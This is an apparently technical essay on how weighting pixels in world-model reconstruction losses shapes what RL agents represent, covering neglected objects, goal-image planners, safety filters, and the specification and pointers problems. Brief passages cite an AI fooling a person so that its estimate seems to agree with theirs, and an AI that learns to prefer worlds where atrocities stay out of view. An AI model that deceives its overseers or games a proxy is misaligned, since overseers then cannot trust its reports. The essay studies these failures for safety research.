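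Frozen models can be usable simulators. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained Atari models on recordings of expert play, using a plain autoencoder and a standard transformer. Policies trained entirely inside these models reached a median score of 0.77, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Larger models trained on a single game sometimes did worse, but training one model on all 26 games removed that problem. This is some of the best evidence for uniform weights, although the expert recordings may have helped by covering the later stages of games.

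Lambert and colleagues described the underlying problem in 2020 and named it objective mismatch. Training improves a model's predictions, but its user wants a high return, and one can improve without the other. Pixel weights are meant to bring the two closer together. An agent's return is a poor test of whether the weights have improved the model, because constant updates can hide the model's errors. Weighted image error is also a poor test, because it assumes the weights are right.

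### A fair comparison

Existing comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares reconstruction with two decoder-free methods, but cautions that the methods' other predictors and loss scales also differ. Speed also matters, since Policy-Shaped Prediction is much slower than DreamerV3, while R2-Dreamer is faster.

For a decisive test, researchers would train models with uniform pixel weights, chosen pixel weights and feature prediction on the same recordings, with equal total computation. That total should include the computation used for segmentation, policy derivatives and the search for good settings. They should also train a model with the chosen weights moved to random places, to check whether their location matters. They would then freeze every model, train several new policies in each, and measure the policies' returns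 in the real environment. The tasks should include small objects, moving distractors and sparse rewards.

They would also have to repeat the test over a wide range of computing budgets. If the advantage of chosen weights disappears as computation grows, the weights help only until more computation is available, as Sutton's argument predicts. If uniform models level off at a lower return, more computation can't replace the weights. Dong and colleagues' results for handled objects suggest the second outcome, but they measured overlap in video rather than return and didn't include a model without a decoder.

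## What happens to the parts of a scene given little weight

Giving one part of an image more weight gives the rest relatively less. If the rest is irrelevant, this leaves more room in the latent state for what matters. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) defend leaving detail out. They compress the features of a general vision network into a small state that covers only the task, and report more precise control as a result.

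One argument against omitting parts of a scene is that people may want to reuse the world model for other tasks. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents reuse as a main advantage, because the same model can serve a new goal or reward without relearning how the world works. An object that didn't matter for the first task may matter for the second. An object may also matter during the first task in a way that the reward doesn't reflect.

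### Black targets, zero weights and small weights

A loss can give little weight to an object in several ways, which affect training differently. Suppose a small warning light covers four pixels, each 1 unit brighter than its black surroundings. Leaving the light out of the reconstruction adds 4 to the unweighted loss.

If a mask removes the light from the target, the target is black there, so drawing the light adds 4 to the image loss and leaving it out adds nothing. Recording the light in the latent state no longer reduces the image loss but still adds to the dynamics loss, so training pushes it out. Some information about the light can remain if it is in front of a marked object, because the decoder then has to draw the black gap that the light leaves in the object.

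With a weight of zero, the light adds nothing to the reconstruction loss whether the model draws it or leaves it out. The dynamics loss still favors leaving it out, so an object that always has zero weight disappears from the latent state, just as it does when the target shows it as black.

Giving neglected pixels black targets and skipping them in training have different effects when the neglect is an occasional mistake. Suppose a segmentation model misses the light in a fraction q of the frames, and the latent state can't predict which ones. With black targets, the decoder's best output for the light is a brightness of 1 − q, or 0.7 if q is 0.3. If training skips the light's pixels in those frames instead, the best output is 1 for any q below 1, because the remaining frames show the light at full brightness. Segmentation Dreamer's selective loss relies on this difference. With it, Kim and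 colleagues recovered many of the missing parts of the cheetah but wrongly included somewhat more background.

With a small positive weight, omitting the light always adds something to the loss, but recording it may add more. Suppose the light's brightness varies unpredictably with a variance of 1, so that omitting it adds S = 4w at a weight of w. Let D be the weighted error that remains after recording it, and c the coefficient on the dynamics loss. If everything is Gaussian, the total is

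D + (c/2) · ln(S/D)

This has its minimum at D = c/2 if S is larger than c/2. Otherwise the best choice is to record nothing. At a weight of 0.1, S is 0.4. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the latent state omits the light, as it would at a weight of zero. With c = 0.1, the coefficient that DreamerV3 applies to its encoder, the threshold is 0.05 and the latent state records the light. The calculation is idealized, since DreamerV3's latent state is not Gaussian and the loss doesn't penalize its first nat of information. But it shows that the latent state can omit an object even when its weight is positive.

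### Why neglect is harder to correct than excess

Giving a patch of wallpaper too much weight wastes some training, but the waste tends to shrink. As the decoder learns to reconstruct the wallpaper, the error there falls, and the wallpaper influences the encoder less. An object given no weight adds nothing to the loss, however badly it is reconstructed, so training can't correct the neglect. Fang and colleagues set a minimum weight for this reason.

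Hutson and colleagues warn that when the weights come from the agent, a bad policy and a bad world model can keep each other from improving, which can make the neglect permanent.

The reward loss might still teach a model about an object that the image loss gives little weight. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how much a model can learn from predicting a single value when the task depends on four hidden variables. The images contained all four, but a distractor with high variance dominated the image loss. A linear readout could recover the variables from the images with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect. When a model in the style of DreamerV3 learned to predict one value related to the task, the same kind of readout recovered the variables from its latent state with an R² of 0.10. When the target covered all four variables, the R² was 0.765.

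When Vakalis raised the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of variables in the latent state rose by the same amount. In this setting, increasing the weight on a single value can't replace the missing targets, which limits how much a larger reward coefficient can help with neglected objects. However, the targets were linear by design, and the model could learn several variables at once from a more complicated reward.

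### The missing ground and the changed task

To test whether the missing ground explained Segmentation Dreamer's weaker result on Cheetah Run, Kim and colleagues added the ground plate to the exact masks. Over four training runs, the agent learned faster and came closer to DreamerV3's performance on a clean background. They show only learning curves, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result supports their explanation. The ground matters because the cheetah pushes off from it, though it's easy to mistake the ground for background. They could notice the problem because they had an agent trained without distractions to compare against. Someone working in a cluttered warehouse would not have that comparison.

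In the first of three further relevant tests of Policy-Shaped Prediction, Hutson and colleagues removed the uniform share that gives every pixel a weight of at least 0.1. Averaged over three runs, scores then rose more slowly at the start of training. This supports their argument that an agent with a poor policy needs to model more of the scene than its policy currently uses. It doesn't show whether the uniform share preserves objects needed only for a later task.

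In the second test, the task switched from Walker Run to Walker Stand after a million steps, and the background still followed the agent's actions. The agent adapted quickly in three runs. But running also requires the walker to stay upright, and both tasks depend on the same body, which already had a high weight. A harder test would make the second task depend on an object that was irrelevant to the first.

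The third test changed the distracting background after a million steps, and the agent again adapted quickly in two runs. This shows that the method can learn to ignore a new distraction, which is a different ability from recovering something it had ignored. Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may make a world model more specific to its task.

### Transfer to new tasks

In these tests the world model kept learning after the change, which makes omission much less serious. The recorded images still contain the neglected object, so training with new weights can add it to the latent state. This is impossible if the world model is frozen. When two scenes differ only in that object and have the same latent state, no new policy or reward predictor that uses the latent state can distinguish them.

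Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, argue that neural world models are generally tied to the task they were trained on. Their model instead predicts the reward from symbolic facts in its latent state. It can switch to a new reward without more experience if that reward depends on the same facts. It still could not switch to a reward for keeping a vase upright if none of the facts described the vase.

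*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) argues the opposite, that a minimal state helps an agent adapt because the agent can reuse what matters for control without carrying irrelevant structure. But its agent also explores each new task to collect informative data, so the two positions are compatible. A minimal state can be a good starting point if the agent gets new data and can extend the state.

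The details a model leaves out may also depend on whether its loss weights come from a value function or a policy. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared an agent that learns values with one that learns a policy directly. Even when the two performed about equally well, they had learned to ignore different distinctions between situations, and this affected how well their learning transferred. Neither agent used a world model, so this is only indirect evidence about reweighted reconstruction losses.

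Removing the decoder doesn't avoid the problem. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026) compares two models trained on the same recordings of an underwater robot, one with reconstruction and one without. When the same kind of small network estimated joint angles and heading from each model's latent state, both errors were about twice as high for the model without reconstruction. That model also lacked the other's object-based structure and object labels, so the comparison can't show how much reconstruction contributed.

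### A vase in the goal image

Some planners, like the one in RoboJEPA, work from a goal image instead of a reward. With z(goal) as the encoded goal image and ẑ as the latent state in which a plan is predicted to end, a common rule is to choose the plan with the lowest

cost = ‖ẑ − z(goal)‖²

Suppose a robot has to push a block to the 10-centimeter mark, and a vase stands in the way. The goal image shows the block at the mark and the vase upright. The latent state contains the block's position in centimeters. If the state also records the vase, it has a second number, which is k when the vase is upright and 0 when it has fallen.

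| Plan | Block ends at | Vase | Cost, vase omitted | Cost, k = 0.5 | Cost, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push straight through | 10 | fallen | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Go around the vase | 10 | upright | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go around, stop 1 cm short | 9 | upright | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the latent state omits the vase, the first two plans score the same, so the planner has no basis to prefer the careful one. If the detour takes too long to finish, the planner must choose between the first and third plans, and it knocks over the vase to gain a centimeter. At k = 0.5, it makes the same choice even when the latent state records the vase. The fallen vase outweighs the missing centimeter only when k is above 1.

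*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this kind of accident, using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. Amodei and colleagues call it a negative side effect and trace it to objectives that cover only part of the environment. Here the goal image did include an upright vase, but the encoder left it out. They discuss penalizing an agent's impact on its surroundings as one remedy, but if the planner measures that impact in the same latent state, the penalty for breaking the vase is also zero.

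Planning for irreversible outcomes has the same limit. The planner in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) generates several possible futures for each plan and scores them by how long they take to reach the goal. A plan to cross thin ice scores badly because some of its futures end in a fall that uses up the rest of the episode. But breaking a vase doesn't delay the block, so this planner has no reason to avoid breaking it either if the latent state omits the vase.

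The case of k = 0.5 has a close parallel in practice. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested a planner without a decoder on nine simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles an object. Moving only the hand by 5 centimeters increased the feature distance that the planner minimizes 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object just far enough off target to fail. A linear readout could recover the object's position from the same features, so the position was there but the distance gave it too little weight. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned predictions, planning toward the final goal image solved none of 72 episodes.

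Using a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration as the goal solved 65 of the 72. Matching the arm's recorded movement also moves the object as it moved in the recording. This could also protect a vase, but only if the demonstrator avoided it and it is still in the same place.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a world model that completely omits an obstacle. A planner uses the model, which has no decoder, to steer a ball through a simulated maze toward a goal image, with a block placed at random in the maze. The camera images show the block, but in 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the latent states in each pair were almost identical. The ball hit the block in 11 percent of 150 episodes. Pixel weights did not cause this omission, but a weighted loss that removed the block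 from the latent state would leave the planner equally unable to avoid it.

### Weight floors, refreshed weights and safety sensors

Defenders of selective weighting can reply that an agent doesn't have to rely on one fixed set of weights. A minimum weight gives every pixel some influence on the loss, the weights can be updated when the task changes, and a separate sensor or network can detect hazards. Methods differ widely in the minimum weight they use, and few experiments test its effect.

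| Method | Smallest pixel weight | What the experiments varied |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation Dreamer | none, because the background target is black | whether the mask includes the ground |
| Policy-Shaped Prediction | 0.1 in every update | whether there is a floor |
| Effect weights of Fang and colleagues | 0.1 on average over training | share of clips with uniform weights, from 5 to 20 percent |
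| Ball term of Lu and colleagues | 1 | extra weight on the ball |

Fang and colleagues did not try a share of zero. Their method also needs the clips with uniform weights to compute its effect weights, so the lower scores at 5 percent could come from worse effect weights rather than a lower floor. Of these tests, only Hutson and colleagues' first isolates the effect of a floor, and it measured learning on a single task.

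The evidence for recomputing weights during training is also indirect. In DRILL, weights that were updated with the current policy led to more success than frozen ones, but they applied to whole frames, so they could not raise the weight of one object within a frame. Fang and colleagues recompute their weights at every step but don't compare them with fixed ones. Recomputing helps a neglected object only if its new weight is higher, which is doubtful when the weights come from a policy that can't respond to the object.

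The evidence for separate safety networks is stronger. Mootz and colleagues added a filter that checks each planned action and brakes if it predicts a collision. They compared a filter that uses the planner's latent state with one that has its own encoder, trained only to predict collisions. They set both to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions.

| Measure | No filter | Filter on planner's latent state | Filter with its own encoder |
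|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | – | 30% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, block only | – | 15% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 72% | 39% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a wall collision | 37% | 1% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in a block collision | 11% | 3% | 1% |

The filter on the planner's latent state met the overall limit of 2 percent but accepted 15 percent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. An average over all dangers can therefore look safe even when the filter does poorly on the one that the latent state omits. Adding collision prediction to the world model's training barely helped. The resulting filter distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one in 10 percent of the pairs, compared with 86 percent for the separate encoder. These results come from one maze and one world model.

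When the camera doesn't show the danger, adding another sensor can help, while a second encoder for the same images can't help much. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only a color camera, it lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it did so every time.

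A third version took only the color camera as input, but its decoder learned to reconstruct the infrared images too. It also lifted the pan every time, though often earlier than necessary. A readout of its encoder recovered no more information about overheating than before, so the extra target may have helped mainly by teaching the model what lifting the pan does. Changing the decoder's target can make an agent safer even when the extra sensor isn't an input.

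In both studies, the researchers knew the danger in advance. Mootz and colleagues labeled collisions with the block as unsafe, and Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy chose an infrared camera because the danger was heat. A filter trained on those labels would not stop a robot from knocking over a vase.

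## Who chooses the weights and whether the specification problem moves

Every way of weighting a reconstruction loss combines a signal, such as a mask or a policy's derivatives, with fixed settings, and a person chooses both. The last column of the table lists what each method misses because of how it works, even if all its networks perform well.

| Method | Source of the weights | What a person still fixes | What it misses by construction |
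|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation Dreamer | a person's list of objects, outlined by a segmentation model | the list, the example masks, the threshold for disputed pixels | objects that are not on the list |
| Ball term of Lu and colleagues | a person's choice of the ball, outlined by SAM 2 | the object, the marked frames, the coefficient λ | rules that have no place in the image |
| VaGraM | derivatives of the value function | the reward | anything that doesn't affect the estimated return |
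| Policy-Shaped Prediction | derivatives of the current policy, averaged within segments | the mixing share, the grid of 256 points that prompts SAM, the cap on derivatives, the strength of the action head | objects that the current policy ignores |
| Deterministic World Model | changes in a finished controller's action when a patch hides part of the image | the patch size, the low and high weights, the coefficient on the control-consistency loss | whatever the controller ignores, and anything outside the physical state |
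| Task Informed Abstractions | reward prediction, with a second model for the rest | the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ | objects that matter but don't help to predict the reward |
| HarmonyDream | the current size of each loss | the formula and the losses it covers | small objects that the reward doesn't reflect |
| MotiF | optical flow | the flow network, the curve that turns flow into weights, λ | objects that matter but stay still |
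| Effect weights of Fang and colleagues | the difference between predictions with and without the action | the share of clips without the action, the noise level | objects that the action doesn't change within the clip |
| Perceptual loss | features of a pretrained network | the network, its layers, the coefficient | whether a feature matters to the task |
| Adversarial loss | a discriminator | its inputs and its coefficient | errors that look realistic |
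| Uniform weights | the camera image alone | the camera's position and resolution | any importance beyond area and contrast |

Some assumptions are built into a method and don't appear as settings. Users of Policy-Shaped Prediction don't have to name any objects, but Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes each pixel belongs to a single object and that objects can be ranked by importance.

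### The relocation argument

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating what a system should care about so that optimizing the statement gives people what they want. The table suggests an argument that reweighting only relocates this problem:

1. A finite model must omit something.
2. What it may omit depends on what people want from it.
3. Any rule for weighting pixels therefore encodes a view of what people want.
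4. Errors in the rule are therefore errors of specification.

If this is right, specifying pixel weights has the same difficulty as specifying rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes an approximation, called a proxy. A mask that sets the pixel weights would also be a proxy.

The least controversial step is that the weights depend on what people want. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a latent state is better because it preserves what its function requires, not because it preserves more. But the degree of dependence varies. For almost any goal, a robot's own body is relevant and sensor noise isn't, so a rule that only removes noise and keeps the body depends very little on what people want. People disagree about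 everything in between, such as the vase next to the robot's path.

Saying that a weighting rule "encodes a view" can mean two things. It can mean that the rule affects what the model keeps, which is true of every rule and also of the choice of camera. Or it can mean that someone has to state their goals to write the rule, which is true of a mask but not of optical flow. The conclusion follows only in the first, weaker sense. Errors in the weights are errors of specification, but the argument doesn't show that they are as common, as harmful or as hard to find as errors in a reward.

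### Whether larger models still have to choose

No model can record everything on a street, but a large model can store the whole game of Pong, including the ball, without leaving anything else out.

In principle, a model could avoid the choice in any environment by keeping an exact belief state, which is the full probability distribution over the environment's possible states given everything the agent has observed. Kim restates the standard result that if the model also knows how the environment changes and how it produces observations and rewards, this distribution is enough to find the best action for any reward defined on the environment's state. But the distribution can take 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a billion, to describe just 30 yes-or-no facts that depend on one another. If the facts are independent, it takes 30. Real scenes are somewhere in between, so extra capacity reduces what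 a model has to omit but doesn't make the exact distribution practical.

A model that predicts images perfectly can also lack facts that a task requires. Suppose a robot's camera shows someone taking a boiled egg out of a pot and putting it next to a raw one. If nobody cracks or spins the eggs, no later image depends on which is which. The model can then discard that fact without making its predictions worse, but a robot that has to serve the boiled egg needs it. This illustrates a general point in Kim's paper, that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations but insufficient for control. More capacity or different pixel weights would not fix the problem.

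A large model can also stop learning too early. Fang and colleagues describe a point where the corrections from different parts of a video cancel. Say that errors on the objects the action affects push one of the network's parameters up with a strength of 2, while errors on the background push it down with a strength of 2. With uniform weights, the parameter stays where it is. Now suppose the affected objects fill a fifth of the video and get an average weight of 3. The rest must then average 0.5 to keep the overall mean at one, and the net push is

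3 · 2 − 0.5 · 2 = 5

so training resumes and the error on the affected objects falls. Fang and colleagues prove that this works whenever the affected positions get above-average weight, if the weights are equal within each region. They don't show how often training gets stuck in this way, and the weighted loss has points of its own where the pushes cancel (for example, at strengths of 1 and −6).

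Growing capacity therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it. It reduces the harm from bad weights most in simple scenes, where they already did little harm.

### Why a mask can be easier to get right than a reward

A mask marks which objects matter but not what should happen to them, so a robot that protects a vase and one that smashes it need the same mask. VaGraM's weights have exactly this property because they are squared derivatives of the value function V, which are the same for V and −V. A mask therefore can't have the wrong sign, an error that is disastrous in a reward.

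Suppose a room contains ten objects, each of which can end up intact or broken. Specifying a mask takes ten yes-or-no answers, one per object, while completely ranking the 1,024 possible outcomes takes about 8,770. Real rewards are much simpler than a complete ranking, because a designer can give each object a value and add up the values, but the designer still has to find ten numbers that balance the objects against one another.

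The robot still needs a reward as well as a mask, and a designer can forget the vase in either. If the chance of forgetting it is 10 percent each time and the mistakes are independent, both include the vase in 81 percent of cases. If the weights are derived from the reward, the designer specifies only the reward, which includes the vase in 90 percent of cases. The best argument for deriving weights from the reward is that it adds no second description of the goal that could be wrong.

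Once someone notices the mistake, the advantage shifts to the separate mask. If the reward omits the vase, a separate mask still includes it nine times out of ten, in which case correcting the reward is enough. Weights derived from the faulty reward would also have neglected the vase, so the world model may need retraining too. In practice, the same person often writes the mask and the reward, and someone who forgets the vase in one will probably forget it in the other, which makes both differences smaller.

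People can also inspect a weight map more easily than a value function. Hutson and colleagues' maps highlighted the simulated cheetah, sometimes only its rear leg when no other leg was near the ground, and became more specific during training. Someone who knows how a cheetah runs can judge whether that makes sense. But a map can become more specific while converging on the wrong object, and a reviewer notices a highlighted lamp more easily than an object that is missing from the map and that the reviewer hasn't thought of.

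### General cues and uniform weights

Weighting pixels by motion or by the effects of actions requires a designer to assume less about what is relevant. Fang and colleagues object that segmentation and optical flow introduce an outside model's errors and define relevance through a fixed procedure. Their method doesn't require a definition of the actor, the object or the point of contact, and the same rule works for robot arms and moving cameras.

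It does, however, assume that a position the action doesn't affect carries no action-related risk, no matter how much it moves. That is a judgment about what matters, and a ball approaching the paddle is a counterexample, since it matters before the action can affect it. Hutson and colleagues similarly criticize earlier methods for building in assumptions about distractors, because the methods fail when a distractor doesn't fit. An error in a general rule recurs in every task, but researchers only have to discover it once, whereas each new list of objects can contain a new mistake.

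The argument doesn't justify uniform weights either, since they rank objects by area and contrast, and hardly anyone would deliberately choose that ranking. Both options are weighting rules to be compared, and a crude mask of the task-relevant object can easily work better than uniform weights, even though uniform weights look neutral.

### Treating the specification as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest handling imperfect specifications differently, by treating a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests the reward on maps with dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that the robot might encounter lava.

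Let φ list how many cells of each terrain a path crosses, and let the true reward be w · φ, where w holds one unknown coefficient per terrain. The designer writes down coefficients w̃. Optimizing them on the training map produces paths with average counts φ̃. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior on the training map, which gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

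Here P(w) is the prior belief about the true coefficients, β is larger for a more reliable designer, and Z(w) accounts for how well other written rewards would have done. No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in every term. The written reward therefore gives no information about the lava coefficient, so the robot should stay as uncertain about it as before.

Suppose every step costs 1. A path of four steps crosses one cell of lava, and a detour takes six steps. If the lava coefficient is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the two paths compare as follows:

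| How the robot scores a path | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward, with 0 for lava | −4 | −6 |
| Average over the three possibilities | −4 | −6 |
| Worst of the three possibilities | −14 | −6 |

Averaging over the possible rewards doesn't help, because they cancel and the robot drives into the lava anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. They acknowledge that this would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggest asking the designer as a next step.

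In one of their experiments, the robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each terrain, and did about as well when the reward was a linear function of 50 raw measurements per cell. In another version, a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and all the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it could label a lava cell as a target. A latent state that covers only the objects on a designer's list has the same problem. Uncertainty about the goal helps little if the representation has already merged the danger with something harmless. The experiments used small grid worlds without a learned world model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

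The same reasoning could apply to masks. If a person marks the important objects in 30 frames, those marks are evidence only about objects in those frames, not about a vase that appears in none of them. A cautious method would give unfamiliar objects an ordinary weight until someone decides whether they matter. None of the methods in the table does this, although a weight floor is a crude substitute.

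This depends on the assumption in *Inverse Reward Design* that the designer's choice is a response to particular scenes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* instead assumes that once you know the true reward, you learn nothing more about the environment from the proxy. The first assumption seems more realistic for masks, since people mark what is in front of them.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by having the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then inferring a single true reward from them. The method assumes that the separate attempts are independent given the true reward. If this held for masks, someone with a 30 percent chance of overlooking an object in one scene would overlook it in all five scenes only 0.2 percent of the time. But the assumption fails for the mistakes that matter most, such as when a person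 regards the ground under the cheetah as background and so leaves it out of all five masks.

### What a mask points to

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that what matters should be specified in pixels. People's values concern things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and the raw data from their eyes don't fully determine those things. In one of Wentworth's examples, an apparent smile might be a grimace. The pointers problem is to find out which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the ones people care about.

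A mask is a pointer in this sense. Someone who marks the white pixels in Pong wants the model to track a ball. Pong is a favorable test for masks because the marked pixels and the ball are almost the same thing. In the example of the two eggs, the marked pixels differ more from what the person wants tracked, because a mask can cover both eggs without indicating that it matters which one is boiled.

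Wentworth also describes an AI that learns a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the pictures. The person doesn't notice an atrocity that the pictures don't draw attention to, and the AI ends up preferring worlds where atrocities stay out of the news. Inspecting weight maps has a milder version of this weakness, because the reviewer judges what the picture shows, which may not include what the reviewer would care about.

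*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates several difficulties that the original post treats as one, including how a small amount of information can point to values, how to infer values from behavior that fits many different values, and what to do when an AI's concepts don't match a person's. Marking a ball with a few clicks is an attempt to point with little information, and it works only because a segmentation model already groups pixels roughly as people do.

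Demski also proposes a useful standard, which is that a person should have grounds to believe the AI's estimate follows the true value of what they care about. Agreement with the person's own estimate isn't enough, because an AI could achieve that by fooling them. By this standard, comparing a world model's latent state with the ball's true position in the simulator is a better test than asking whether the generated video looks right.

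In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later proved when one model's variables must translate into another's. The two models make the same predictions about observations that divide into parts, and each model's hidden variables explain all the dependence between the parts. One model's variable must then be a function of the other's, whatever the other model's variable is, if and only if each part alone is also enough to determine the first variable. The temperature of a gas meets these conditions because it can be determined from any region of the gas, and the regions are independent once the temperature is known. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

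This could help a person find the ball inside a model that has learned about it, but it doesn't determine which things a model should learn about. In the earlier example of a ball and a background, any two background pixels reveal the background's brightness and any two ball pixels reveal the ball's, so both variables qualify. A model that omits the ball also doesn't predict the ball's pixels as a person would, so the assumption of equal predictions fails for the ball. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) adds that this line of work has too few worked examples and ties the mathematics to them too loosely.

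### When the policy overlooks the ball

When a policy sets the weights, the world model may never learn to represent an object that the policy ignores. Hutson and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and mix in uniform weights to reduce it.

The ball-and-background example shows how far that remedy reaches. The latent state has room for one number, and it stores the ball only if each ball pixel has more than 7.5 times the weight of a background pixel. With Policy-Shaped Prediction's formula and perfect segmentation, the weights depend on what the policy responds to:

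| Policy responds to | Weight of a ball pixel | Weight of a background pixel | Ratio | Latent state stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the ball | 922 | 0.1 | 9,217 | ball |
| everything equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | background |
| only the background | 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.08 | background |

The conditions in the first and last rows are both self-sustaining. A policy that uses the ball keeps it in the latent state, while a policy that has only the background to work with keeps the ball out. An untrained policy starts near the middle row, because its derivatives are close to random, and then moves to the last row. The uniform share can't prevent this, because even fully uniform weights favor the background. If every derivative is exactly zero, the method falls back on uniform weights, with the same result.

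Two things can break the circle. The first is a latent state with room for a second number, because then even a small weight is eventually enough to add the ball. This is probably the usual situation in Hutson and colleagues' tasks, where the uniform share did speed up early learning. The second is the reward loss, which doesn't depend on the policy's derivatives. If the reward is proportional to the ball's brightness, as before, the latent state will encode the ball when the reward coefficient is above 26 under uniform weights, or above 39 with the weights in the last row.

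Fang and colleagues' effect weights are also circular. A model that hasn't learned that a push moves a cup makes nearly the same prediction for the cup with and without the action, so the cup gets little weight. The clips with uniform weights are meant to prevent permanent neglect, but the network doesn't receive the action in those clips, so they can teach it how the cup usually moves but not how it responds to a push. The network has to learn that from the other clips, where the cup's weight is low. This should slow learning more often than it stops it, because the measured effect is unlikely to be exactly zero and what the network learns about the cup's motion from the uniform-weight clips can carry over to the others.

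### Checking a controller with its own saliency

Geng and colleagues' Deterministic World Model looks like the clearest case of circular weights. It replaces the camera in a safety proof, and its loss weights come from the controller that the proof is meant to check. The generated images are most accurate in the parts that controller already responds to. If the controller doesn't respond to something important, the images may leave it out too.

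Reproducing the controller's blind spots does no harm in itself here, and the safety check requires it. The safety property concerns the physical state, for example that a car never hits the vehicle ahead, and the dynamics come from known equations. The image affects the outcome only through the controller's action. If the generated image and the real image lead to the same action in every state the car can reach, the two trajectories are identical, even if the rest of the image is wrong. A controller that fails to respond to the vehicle ahead will also fail to brake in the proof, and the verifier will find the collision.

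The weak point is the condition that the actions agree in every state. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the drawn images, and they leave transfer to the real system for future work. On test images, they measure an average difference in actions of 0.025 for the braking task, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average doesn't bound the worst case, and small differences can matter where a property barely holds.

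In the braking task, the car must also stop no farther than 3.5 from the vehicle ahead. Suppose it starts at a distance of 7.4 with a speed of 6 and, in the proof, slows down at a constant rate of 4.5. It travels 6² / (2 · 4.5) = 4 and stops at 3.4, which satisfies the property. Now suppose the real images make the controller brake harder by 0.025 throughout. If full braking adds 10 to the deceleration, the rate becomes 4.75, so the car travels about 3.8, stops at 3.6 and violates the property. A certificate with a wider margin would still hold despite this error. Geng and colleagues suggest statistically bounding the difference between the two trajectories, which would show how wide the margin has to be.

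Changing the weights also wouldn't let the decoder draw things that its inputs don't describe. In the braking task, it draws each image from the state, which contains only the distance and the speed, so it can't draw a pedestrian or glare on the road. A real controller might react to the glare, and the proof wouldn't cover that reaction.

The circularity becomes harmful if someone reuses the images to check a different controller, which may depend on regions that the old one ignored. Training a new controller on these images would be worse, because the old controller's blind spots would shape the new one. This also happens in Policy-Shaped Prediction, but there fresh camera images can correct the blind spots.

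### What would show that the problem had shrunk

Reweighting shrinks the specification problem if people make fewer consequential mistakes for the same effort, or catch more of them in time. Most existing experiments can't show whether it does, because the same researchers design the task, know which objects matter and choose the weights.

A better experiment would separate these roles. One group would mark the objects relevant to a task, and another, given equal time, would write a reward from which a method derives weights. A third group, who had seen neither the masks nor the rewards, would build new scenes in which further objects matter. The researchers would then count how many of these objects were missing from each world model's latent state, using the simulator's true positions as the reference. They would include a model with uniform weights and the same total computation. Before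 training, they would also ask reviewers to look for omissions in the masks and rewards, since being easy to inspect only helps if inspection finds mistakes. If the masks led to fewer omissions, or reviewers caught more of the omissions in them, the problem would have shrunk and not just moved.

A second test is whether the remaining settings, such as the coefficient, work for many tasks without being changed. If they do, a person only has to name the object. If each task needs a new search guided by the true return, the return is supplying information that the weights were meant to supply. The evidence is mixed. The best coefficient for the Pong ball changed with the recordings, and Fang and colleagues' weights needed careful tuning. Hutson and colleagues kept their mixing share at 0.9 in every experiment, which is more encouraging, but all of those experiments used simulated robots from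 a single benchmark family.
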